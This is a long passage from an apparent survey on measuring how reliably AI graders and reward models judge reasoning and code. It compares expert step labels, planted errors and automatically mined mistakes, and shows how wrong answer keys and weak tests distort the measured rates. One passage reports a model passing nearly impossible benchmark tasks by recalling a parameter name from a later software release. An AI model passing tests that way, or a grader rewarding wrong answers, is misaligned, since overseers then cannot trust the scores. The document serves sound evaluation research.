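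The strict rule determines most of the negative labels. Experts judged 780 of the 1,860 steps wrong. The published error rates imply that 158 of the 200 responses contain at least one wrong step, so 158 of the wrong steps are first errors and the other 622 come later. Annotators for ProcessBench would not have judged these later steps, which account for about 80% of the negative labels. Because a grader's score on individual steps depends heavily on whether it applies the same rule, Pandit and colleagues state the rule in the grader's instructions.

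Knowing where the first error is helps show whether a grader rejected a response for the right reason. When GPT-5 judged every step, it found fault with 148 of the 158 flawed responses, but the published rates imply that its first objection fell on the first wrong step in only 107 of them. For gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, the numbers were 122 and 67. Some of the other first objections may have been only a step or so away from the real error. Others may have been to sound steps, in which case the grader rejected a flawed response by luck. Scoring only the verdict on the whole response would count all of these rejections as successes.

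Self-correction makes the choice harder. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the First Error* that models which reason at length often notice and fix their own mistakes. Labels that treat every step after the first error as wrong would penalize these corrections. Yang and colleagues instead count a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake (error propagation) and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach (error cessation).

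Yang and colleagues also tested three graders on solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some had no errors, while others contained errors that the model later corrected, and the researchers counted both kinds as correct.

| Grader | Accuracy on error-free solutions | Accuracy on self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

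Under the rules for ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, a self-corrected solution still contains a wrong step, so a grader would be right to reject it. The better rule depends on what the grader reads in training. Pandit and colleagues asked for finished, exam-style proofs, in which a false step is a defect even if the model retracts it later. If the grader will read a model's working, including its false starts, the rules of Yang and colleagues fit better. First-error labels are enough for a builder who gives one reward to each finished response, but rewarding steps separately requires labels beyond the first error.

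### When the experts disagree

One objection to expert labels is that experts often disagree. Zheng and colleagues started with three annotators per solution and added up to two more until three of them gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 48% of the flawed ones and 80% of the sound ones. For GSM8K, the figures were 67% and 96%. Across all four collections, including the discarded solutions, the first three annotators agreed on slightly under half of the solutions.

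Some of this disagreement is harmless if the test only checks whether a grader accepts or rejects whole responses. Three annotators may all consider a solution wrong but place the first error in different steps. Since they agree that the solution is wrong, the builder could keep it.

Disagreement over right-answer solutions is more serious, because these are the cases for which a builder hires experts. Uesato and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

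κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On Uesato and colleagues' training data, which included many solutions with wrong answers, two annotators chose the same first error 92% of the time, for a κ of 0.915. On solutions with right answers, they agreed on whether the reasoning was sound 87% of the time, but κ was only 0.34. These two values imply that chance alone would produce about 80% agreement, because annotators approved most of these solutions. For one of the better models, at least one of the two annotators found a mistake in 8.3% of the right-answer solutions, but both did in only 0.6%. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually comes from one clear mistake, while a flaw in a right-answer solution can be subtle. Some objections were also trivial, such as when an annotator marked a solution wrong because of a blank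 step before the final answer.

Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable but the test set easier. Suppose a grader judges 80% of the remaining solutions correctly but guesses on the discarded 30% and gets half of them right. Its accuracy on the full set would be 71%. The discards also make the main result of ProcessBench less certain. If the 30% rate applied to Omni-MATH solutions with correct final answers, the researchers read about 714 of them to keep 500. The share of those 714 with a wrong step would be 36% if all the discarded solutions were sound and 66% if all were flawed. Either way, an answer key would mislabel a large share of them.

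Other projects settle disputes instead of discarding them. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts separately graded 48 solutions to olympiad problems from 0 to 7, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each. Pandit and colleagues put every response through three rounds of review after the first annotation. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by models, judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of proofs. Marking uncertain verdicts seems the most useful of these methods for testing graders, because a builder can report scores with and without the doubtful cases. When experts settle on one grade, readers can't tell that they first disagreed unless the builder also publishes the two original grades.

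### What the annotators have in front of them

Experts may also rely too heavily on the reference solution. An annotator who compares a response with the official proof could reject a valid argument because it takes another route, or accept a weak one because it looks familiar. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar problem when they asked annotators to rewrite wrong steps. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had been following a different valid approach. The researchers stopped asking for rewrites and asked only for the position of the first mistake.

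Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions for this reason and gave annotators only the correct final answer, which helped them notice their own misunderstandings. This was feasible for MATH problems, but when ProcessBench annotators were unsure how to solve an olympiad problem, they became hesitant and worked more slowly and less accurately. Zheng and colleagues therefore provided reference solutions and instructed annotators to check the model's steps one by one. Pandit and colleagues also provided them, but told annotators that the reference was only one of several possible approaches. Providing a reference may be the best option for the hardest problems, since an expert who cannot solve a problem can hardly judge an unusual solution to it.

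An annotator who sees that a solution ends in the wrong answer knows that there is an error to find. Zheng and colleagues report that annotators called a wrong-answer solution fully correct in fewer than 1% of cases, which the researchers then removed. But annotators get no such warning when the final answer is right, and the low κ that Uesato and colleagues found for right-answer solutions suggests that they miss more errors there.

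A newer risk is that experts rely on a language model. Pandit and colleagues allowed annotators to use one as an aid, along with web searches and mathematical software. In the Open Proof Corpus, judges saw a summary of each proof's possible issues written by OpenAI's o4-mini. If experts adopt a model's opinions, a set built from their labels will favour that model as a grader. The corpus's builders compared o4-mini's own verdicts with the judges' before and after introducing the summaries, and found no significant change in agreement. They still withheld the summaries in experiments where a model selected the best of several proofs. The comparison takes little effort, and any builder whose annotators use a model could repeat it.

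### Hours per label

Pandit and colleagues employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a response took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. For 200 responses this comes to 510 hours, which fits their stated total of more than 500. Responses averaged 9.3 steps, so each step label took about 16 minutes of expert time.

At this rate, reading the 700 responses in JudgeBench would take about 1,800 hours. The 81,760 responses that Frick and colleagues labelled automatically would take more than 208,000 hours, or about a hundred people working full time for a year. Most of those responses are easier to read than olympiad proofs, so they would take less time than this, but still too much for expert labelling to be practical.

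Asking judges for a single verdict on each proof saves time. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus mark each proof as correct or incorrect and give a written reason, and they can comment on individual sentences. They judged more than 5,000 proofs and found 43% correct, according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a review of AI in mathematical research. A builder can use such a set to measure a grader's FAR and FRR on whole proofs. The written reasons also give the builder some idea of whether the grader rejected a proof on the same grounds as the judges, though comparing reasons takes more work than comparing step numbers.

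Another way is to have a model prepare the marking scheme. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a set of proofs from six competitions that experts graded from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the scheme for each problem, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. More than one annotator graded 41% of the solutions, and their grades were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. This is good agreement for partial credit. But if only complete proofs are rewarded, a grader who gives a 6 and one who gives a 7 disagree on whether the policy gets any reward.

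The time that expert reading takes also limits how precisely a builder can measure a grader. GPT-5 accepted 10 of the 158 flawed responses in Hard2Verify, an FAR of 6.3%. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 11%. Its FRR is even less certain, because only 42 responses are free of errors and each one changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points. Halving the width of these intervals would take about four times as many responses, or about 2,000 hours of reading.

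## Whether planted errors can stand in for real ones

The experts who labelled Hard2Verify spent about two and a half hours on each response. Planting errors avoids most of that work, because whoever plants an error already knows where it is. Researchers dispute whether a grader that catches planted errors will also catch the ones a model makes by itself.

Planting errors to test a checker is a practice much older than language models. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of tests for hardware designs, traces it to mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed for software. In mutation testing, programmers put small faults into a working program and count how many of the faulty versions, or mutants, its test suite detects.

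### What a builder can control

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took mathematical solutions from PRM800K in which every step was correct and had GPT-4o rewrite them to plant one of eight kinds of error, such as circular reasoning, a missing condition, or a theorem applied where it does not hold. A ninth category contains correct solutions that reach the answer by different routes. The set has 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, including about 750 items for each kind of error.

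With so many items of each kind, a builder can see where a grader is weak. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model for mathematics, scored 79 out of 100 on confidently stated falsehoods but only 50 on redundant steps, where people scored 80. Checking only final answers would not reveal the weakness on redundant steps, because a redundant step doesn't change the answer.

Planting errors also lets builders include faults that seldom appear in a sample of real mistakes. *BugGen 2.0* (Luu, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that plants as many bugs in a hardware design as the user requests. Conventional algorithms choose where each bug goes, and a language model writes the change. In the experiments, the tool always produced the requested number of bugs that compile and fail at least two tests, and it covered at least 14 of the 16 kinds of mutation the researchers had specified.

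Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also controlled severity. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. A subtle mathematical error flips the sign of a minor term, a clear one swaps an operator, and a blatant one makes the physical dimensions absurd. Each paper has three altered copies, normally with four errors each, and an unaltered copy for counting false alarms. Almost all the AI reviewers found more errors as severity rose.

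Peer review has no answer key, but someone who plants an error in a paper knows where it is. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these removed a paper's statement that its authors had reported every measure and exclusion.

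### What the planted label leaves out

When a benchmark builder plants an error, only that error has a known label. The papers in Litvak's benchmark already had flaws that nobody had assessed. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on these papers, and since no one knows how many were justified, the benchmark cannot measure false rejections. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on their unaltered copies, but they had to run code and use computer algebra and panels of language models to decide which objections were wrong.

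A planted change may also turn out not to be an error. Five volunteers checked a tenth of PRMBench and judged just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If that rate holds for the whole set, nearly 500 items may have a faulty label.

A larger problem is that planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Litvak says he does not know whether his do. He notes that individual errors may differ from those researchers make, and that their proportions may be wrong because he sampled evenly from a list of categories. Zubeldia and colleagues admit something similar about their own categories.

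Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models saturated the benchmark immediately, so he revised the set over several rounds. A detection rate of 71% therefore depends partly on when he stopped revising.

He also suggests correcting the proportions by running AI reviewers on real papers, sorting their findings by category, and dividing each count by the fraction of planted errors in that category that the reviewers catch. If they catch 10% of the planted errors, the estimated number of real ones is ten times what they found. He notes that this fails for any type of error that no system detects. It also assumes that planted and real errors in the same category are equally easy to catch, which is the point in dispute.

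### Real and planted bugs in the same designs

Mahmud (2026) tested that assumption directly in *RTLReviewBench*. In the benchmark, language models review hardware modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The reviewer reads a specification and one module, then judges without running the module whether it is correct.

For each of 42 designs, Mahmud had three versions of the module: a correct reference, one with a real bug, and a mutant. The real bugs were made by a language model trying to write the module from its specification. The mutant was the reference with one small change, such as a swapped operator or a reversed equality test. Both kinds of faulty module came from the collection behind *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (2026), and Mahmud kept only those that failed in simulation. Comparing bugs within a design rules out the possibility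 that the real ones came from harder designs.

Twelve models reviewed all the modules, which gives 504 verdicts of each kind.

| | With real bugs | With mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty modules accepted, all twelve models | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Faulty modules accepted, Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 (21.4%) | 4 of 42 (9.5%) |
| Faulty modules accepted, other eleven models | 19 of 462 (4.1%) | 5 of 462 (1.1%) |
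| Correct modules rejected, all twelve models | 111 of 504 (22.0%) | 104 of 504 (20.6%) |

The models missed real bugs about three times as often as mutants. The last row is a control. The correct modules were the same in both conditions, so the difference of seven rejections there reflects variation between runs.

Mahmud used McNemar's exact test, which is designed for paired results, to check whether chance could explain the gap in missed bugs. Each pair consists of one model's verdicts on the real bug and the mutant in one design. The test excludes pairs in which the model caught both or missed both, because they don't show which was harder to catch. If the two kinds of bug are equally hard, the remaining pairs should split like tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the model missed both bugs in three pairs. That would leave 25 pairs in which it missed only the real bug and six in which it missed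 only the mutant. In 31 tosses of a fair coin, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries, which is consistent with the published p-value of less than 0.001.

Mahmud's tentative explanation is that a mutant changes one visible token in otherwise correct code, while a model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. The breakdown by type of mutation suggests that this explanation doesn't hold for every mutant. On a slightly larger set of 50 mutants, six of the ten misses were on mutants that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Models missed these 5.0% of the time, almost as often as real bugs, and never missed a swapped logical operator. Only ten mutants had swapped outcomes, so one or two hard ones could account for all six misses, but the type of mutation may matter as much as whether the bug was planted.

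### How much weight the hardware result can bear

There were only 37 misses, and Llama 3.3 70B made 13 of them. Leaving it out does not weaken the pattern, since the other eleven models missed 19 real bugs and five mutants. Still, no single model missed enough bugs for its difference to be statistically significant.

The test also treats the 504 pairs as independent, although twelve models reviewed the same 42 designs. If one subtle bug fooled several models, the p-value overstates the evidence. Counting designs instead of verdicts would avoid this problem.

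Some of the gap may come from memorization. Mahmud warns that the reference modules may be in the models' training data. A reviewer that has memorized the reference could easily spot a single altered token, but memorization may help less with a module that another model wrote from scratch, since that module may differ from the reference throughout.

The real bugs all came from Qwen2.5-Coder, which is older than most of the reviewers. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to detect, so the gap could be wider for a current policy. It could also be narrower in other fields, since the bugs were in short hardware modules and nobody knows how far the result applies to mathematics or prose.

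Planted errors that are too easy might still be good enough for choosing between graders, provided that the best grader still comes first. Ranking the twelve models by overall accuracy gives nearly the same order with real bugs as with mutants (a rank correlation of about 0.95). But most of this agreement comes from the correct modules, which are the same in both conditions and are where the models make most of their errors. The models miss too few bugs to be ranked by those misses.

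Rare false acceptances can still matter when most of a policy's answers are wrong. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of corrupted solutions and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. At those rates, if a policy answers correctly 10% of the time, 77% of the responses the model accepts would be correct. If the model accepted natural mistakes three times as often as planted ones, as the hardware reviewers did, the share would fall to 53%. Nobody has shown that the factor of three applies to this model, but a builder who tests only on planted errors could not rule it out.

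### When planted errors are the harder ones

In an OpenAI study of code review, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that planted bugs were harder to detect than natural ones. They trained a model called CriticGPT to review code and tested it on two collections of programs. For the first, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs. They asked the contractors to confirm that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The second contained programs in which a person rating ChatGPT's answers had already noticed a clear problem.

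The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch than the natural ones. This is partly because the contractors aimed for bugs that a critic would miss, while the natural collection could include only bugs that somebody had found. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between the two distributions as a key limitation of their work.

Real mistakes can also mislead if the set contains only the ones people noticed. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it raised a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The answers CriticGPT flagged were probably worse than average, so the critiques do not explain the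 whole difference, but the first raters had clearly missed some errors. Labelling mistakes with an answer key avoids this bias because nobody has to notice them first.

*DataTrace* (2026) also found planted faults harder than real ones, in a task where AI agents look for the cause of a failure in a data pipeline. GPT-5's first guess was right for 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones, and GPT-5 mini's for 19% and 45%. GPT-4o mini did about equally badly on both, at 11% and 10%. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but three models are too few to establish much, and the real faults came from only ten incidents. The two sets also had no family of faults in common. Almost all the real incidents involved mistaken logic with no visible symptom, while the planted faults included structural failures, some of which produced explicit symptoms.

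In a third case, there was hardly any gap between planted and real errors. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) used a language model to write errors into clean tables of data. Three existing error detectors scored about as well on these as on real errors, and the match was especially close for the most effective detector.

A planted set can evidently be too easy, too hard or about right, depending on who plants the errors and how. A builder therefore cannot use the ratio from the hardware study to correct scores on another planted set.

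Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reach a similar conclusion for prose from a survey of tests for hallucinations, fluent statements that the evidence does not support. They separate natural errors from those that researchers provoked or constructed, and argue that scores are directly comparable only when the tests have sufficiently similar distributions of cases. Their experiment compares scoring methods, so it does not measure how much natural and constructed errors differ.

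### Copying a model's own errors

One remedy would be to plant errors that closely match the ones a model makes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, hoping to train small models to correct themselves. They used worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted wrong steps at random places, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

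The researchers designed the planted errors after studying what the models got wrong. To check whether these errors matched real ones on multiplication, they took 100 faulty solutions from each of three models and cut each one off just before its first wrong step. Their error generator then produced 10,000 possible wrong steps. The model's exact error was among them in 99% of cases for Gemma-3, and in 95% and 96% for the other two models.

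The training still failed. Afterward, Gemma-3 recognized 83% of planted errors in multiplication but only 20% of the natural errors made by a copy trained on correct solutions. Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of such natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the original error. The largest drop between planted and natural errors, from 94% to 8%, was for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku, where the researchers had not measured how well the planted errors matched natural ones.

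Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. The generator can reproduce the wrong step, but a model's own errors occur in particular situations, perhaps those where the model would also judge the wrong step correct. A grader closely related to the policy might misjudge the same steps, and randomly placed errors would seldom test for that.

However, this experiment concerns training and does not show that planted errors make a bad test. The models were trained on planted errors and never on natural ones, so they may have learned to recognize signs that an error was planted. A grader trained on neither kind might show a much smaller gap. Planted errors can also help in training. McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without them did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, possibly because raters agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug for reference.

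Errors written by a language model, as in Song and colleagues' work, can also be too easy to spot. In early trials by Wu and colleagues, models often announced that they were making a mistake or wrote implausible mistakes, so a grader could reject the response without following the reasoning. McAleese and colleagues checked for such clues by training classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small classifiers struggled, though larger ones did better. Anyone who builds a set of planted errors could run the same check before using it to test a grader.

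### Dividing the work, and a test that could settle it

Planted errors are best for diagnosis because the builder knows the exact flaw and can easily check whether a grader rejected a response for the right reason. To check this for real bugs, Mahmud needed two language models to judge the graders' explanations, a third to break ties, and a person to review every explanation the judges called false. In that test, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

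Mined mistakes are better than planted ones for estimating how many wrong responses a grader will reward, provided they come from the policy or a model close to it. That estimate depends on how often each kind of error occurs, and when errors are planted, the person planting them decides this. Mined mistakes are a poor way to study rare faults, because even a large sample may contain only a few.

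Extending Mahmud's design to mathematics and ordinary code could show whether planted errors can ever replace mined ones. For each question, researchers would collect a correct response, a natural mistake by a current model, and several planted errors made in different ways, such as a single edit, a language model's rewrite, and a bug that a person inserted to fool a grader. They would match the planted errors to the natural one by type and position where possible, and test several graders on all of them. *OptArgus* (2026) has some of the data needed for such a study in mathematical optimization. It supplements its planted errors with expert-labelled attempts by 13 models at the same 484 problems.

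The test would need more questions than the hardware study had. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between rates of 5.6% and 1.8% in a single grader, it would need about 400 matched questions. Builders could use a way of planting errors to estimate natural false acceptance rates if it gave rates close to those for graders and generators the researchers had not used to design it. If only the ranking of the graders matched, builders could use it to choose a grader, but they would still need mined mistakes to find out how often that grader accepts a wrong answer.

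## How often automatic labels are wrong and what correcting them costs

Testing a grader on mined mistakes measures how often it accepts wrong answers only if those answers are actually wrong. Answer keys, matching programs and unit tests all mislabel some responses. A good grader may accept only a few real mistakes in a hundred, so a few wrong labels in a hundred are enough to make the measurement unreliable.

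Suppose a share e of the supposed mistakes are in fact correct. The grader accepts the real mistakes at its FAR. If it treats the mislabelled responses like any other correct ones, it accepts them at a rate of 1 − FRR. The builder therefore measures

measured FAR = (1 − e) × FAR + e × (1 − FRR)

If a grader has a true FAR of 2% and an FRR of 5%, and e is 5%, its measured FAR is about 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Out of 1,000 answers labeled as mistakes, it accepts about 67. Of these, 19 are grader errors and the other 48 are correct answers that were mislabeled.

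Label errors can also make a worse grader rank above a better one. A second grader with a true FAR of 3% and a true FRR of 40% is worse than the first on both rates, but its measured FAR on the same set is 5.9%, which is lower than the first grader's. This happens because it rejects many correct responses, including some that are mislabelled as incorrect.

Wrong labels also distort the measured false rejection rate (FRR). If a share d of the responses labeled correct are actually wrong, the measured FRR is (1 − d) × FRR + d × (1 − FAR), where FRR and FAR are the grader's true false rejection and false acceptance rates. This happens when the builder wants sound reasoning but Olympiad solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps are labeled correct.

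### Six bad pairs in a hardware benchmark

Mahmud's hardware benchmark originally had 120 pairs of modules, each with one correct module and one that had failed in simulation. Mahmud then looked at modules that had failed only a few of the simulator's checks and found six that did the same thing as the reference. Three contained an explicit delay, so their output lagged behind the test's clock although the logic was identical. The other three failed because of how the simulator handles the first instant of a run. All twelve models rightly judged one of these modules correct.

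The six modules made up 5% of the supposedly faulty ones but accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Removing them lowered the models' average FAR from 8.2% to 4.3%. With an e of 5% and the models' average FRR of 24%, the formula predicts a measured FAR of 7.9%, close to the 8.2% found before the removal.

The bad labels had also made most of the models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from a fine-tuned code generator, which produced ten of the faulty modules. Mahmud traced these apparent misses to the three modules with delays. On the other seven, nine of the twelve models missed no bugs.

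### Matching programs that reject correct answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest audit of answer matching. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and Prime Verifier, a widely used matching program, compared the answers with the key. The program rejected 226,000 responses that gave an answer in the required format. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared each rejected response with the key, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct.

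Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and found one that was wrong, so the two models seldom accepted a wrong answer as correct. The check did not measure how many correct answers the models missed, so the true share may be higher than 38.5%. The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the answer key, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

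A builder who used the 226,000 rejected responses as mined mistakes would measure an FAR of at least 38.5% for a perfect grader, because at least that share of them were correct. If nearly all of the million or so responses were in the required format, the matching program rejected only about a tenth of the correct ones. These still made up a large share of the rejected responses because the model got most of the problems right and made relatively few real mistakes.

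If a matching program rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the share of wrong labels depends on the pass rate as follows.

| Pass rate on the question | Share of supposed mistakes that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 47% |

Labels are therefore wrong most often on questions that are easy for the generator, and switching to a stronger generator raises the error rate unless the questions also get harder.

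Error rates also vary with the subject and the software. According to studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, matching programs accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science. In another study they cite, four configurations of common mathematical checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. Checkers accept wrong answers less often than they reject correct ones, but one configuration accepted any answer off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

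A language model that sees the reference answer usually grades complicated answers more accurately than a matching program does. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar expressions. They collected 168 cases in which a matching program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether a response matched the reference. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. This is strong evidence for trusting o3 over the program on such answers, but the program was right in about ten cases, and a sample of disagreements cannot reveal errors that both checkers made.

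### Wrong answer keys

A checker that can parse every notation will still mislabel responses if the key is wrong. In the soda problem from GSM8K, a response that correctly gives 14 is labeled incorrect, and one that gives 11 is labeled correct. Wrong keys are especially harmful in sets that require one correct and one incorrect response to each question. A question with a wrong key can enter such a set only if some response matches that key, so the pair usually consists of a wrong response labeled correct and a right response labeled incorrect. A grader that judges both responses correctly is then marked wrong on both.

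Even experts can badly underestimate how many answer keys are wrong. The research organization Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote and peer-reviewed. When Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed again, about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports an original estimate of 7% and known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems at the time of writing.

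In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, after a human review. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate counted ambiguous problem statements and faulty checking scripts as well as wrong answers, and some of the 147 errors may have been minor. Still, different definitions of an error can't easily explain the whole gap between 5% and 42%. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer who only reads the official solution could easily miss an error in it.

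### Wrong step labels

Gupta and Joshi also report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. They take the figure from another study, so it deserves some caution, but it is plausible because annotators had to meet only a modest entry requirement. Lightman and colleagues describe a smaller problem with their automatic answer checking. They selected convincing solutions with wrong answers for annotators to label, but checking errors sometimes let correct solutions in.

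Many groups estimate step labels by sampling instead of collecting them from humans, a method that *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes. A model receives the problem and the solution up to the step being labeled, then completes the solution several times. The step's score is the share of completions that reach the right final answer, and a threshold converts that score into a label.

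Sampling completions from a step measures whether the model can still succeed after it, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, giving that step a good score, and a weak model may fail after a sound one. Chance adds more errors. If a sound step leads to the right answer 60% of the time, and a step is labelled correct when at least four of eight completions succeed, the sound step will be labelled wrong in 17% of cases.

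*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) used sampled labels for reasoning about software tests. The researchers then read 450 step labels themselves and corrected 46 (10%). That error rate may be tolerable in training data, but in a test set the wrong labels would far outnumber the false acceptances of a grader with an FAR of 2%.

### Tests that reject good programs and pass bad ones

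SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix. In 2024, OpenAI selected these 500 tasks by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not specify, and in 26 they checked for features it did not mention.

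One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if its author chose another name. In another task, the description covers only one of three problems that the developers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, but those tasks supply most mined mistakes. When OpenAI published the audit, the best model on the benchmark scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 tasks. Since the benchmark has 82 known flawed tasks, many of those failures could be working programs.

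Some models do pass flawed tests, which can be just as bad for someone building a labeled set. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning referred to a later release of the project that introduced a parameter the tests required. A set built from such a task might label one program correct and an equally good one incorrect only because the first program's model remembered the parameter's name. No grader could tell from the task description and the code which program was labeled correct.

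OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which two groups then reviewed in parallel. In the first group, AI agents that could run the code reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and the group judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall. The reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

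Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes and enters the test set labeled as correct instead of as a mistake. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. When a grader correctly rejects such a fix, the rejection is counted as false.

Weak tests are common in older code benchmarks too. One example is HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Researchers cited by Gupta and Joshi expanded its tests about 80-fold, and measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. They also found errors in 11% of its reference solutions.

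### Repairing the labels

Tests added to correct the labels on code can themselves be faulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of the disputed programs were wrong. In another study they cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair a benchmark were defective and rejected the reference solution.

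Running the reference solution catches defects of that kind and takes almost no effort. Mahmud ran every reference module through its own test and removed nine of 274 candidates from one source and two of 89 from another because the reference failed. The method can't detect tests that are too strict, however, because developers wrote them to fit the reference. The fix that defines get_annotation, for example, passes. A builder needs at least one other correct solution, written by someone who hadn't seen the reference, to expose such a test.

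The usual way to correct labels for answers in mathematics and science is to add a second checker. JudgeBench, for example, dropped every response on which a language model and the matching program disagreed. This removes many bad labels with little work, but it also removes real mistakes that are hard to recognize. Suppose a grader accepts 1% of the 950 mistakes on which the two checkers agree and 30% of the 50 on which they disagree. Its true false acceptance rate (FAR) is about 2.5%, but the FAR measured after dropping those 50 is 1%.

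The bias grows with the similarity between the second checker and the grader. If both are the same model and give the same verdicts, removing disagreements leaves a test set on which the grader makes no errors. Using a different model reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, because models share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together carried about as much information as two independent ones.

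Removal can also change the mix of solution lengths in a set. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines a filter for training data that keeps a solution only if a language model's verdicts on its steps match the existing labels. The model matches the labels less often on long solutions, so the filter removes a larger share of them. In a test set, such a filter would hide how graders perform on long responses.

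*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models. Three small language models compared the responses with the reference answers, and a matching program also checked those in mathematics. The researchers discarded responses as too easy when these checkers agreed. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, then judged the remaining responses several times with different instructions. Those on which its verdicts agreed went into a training set. People labelled the others, and most of these became the test set, VerifierBench.

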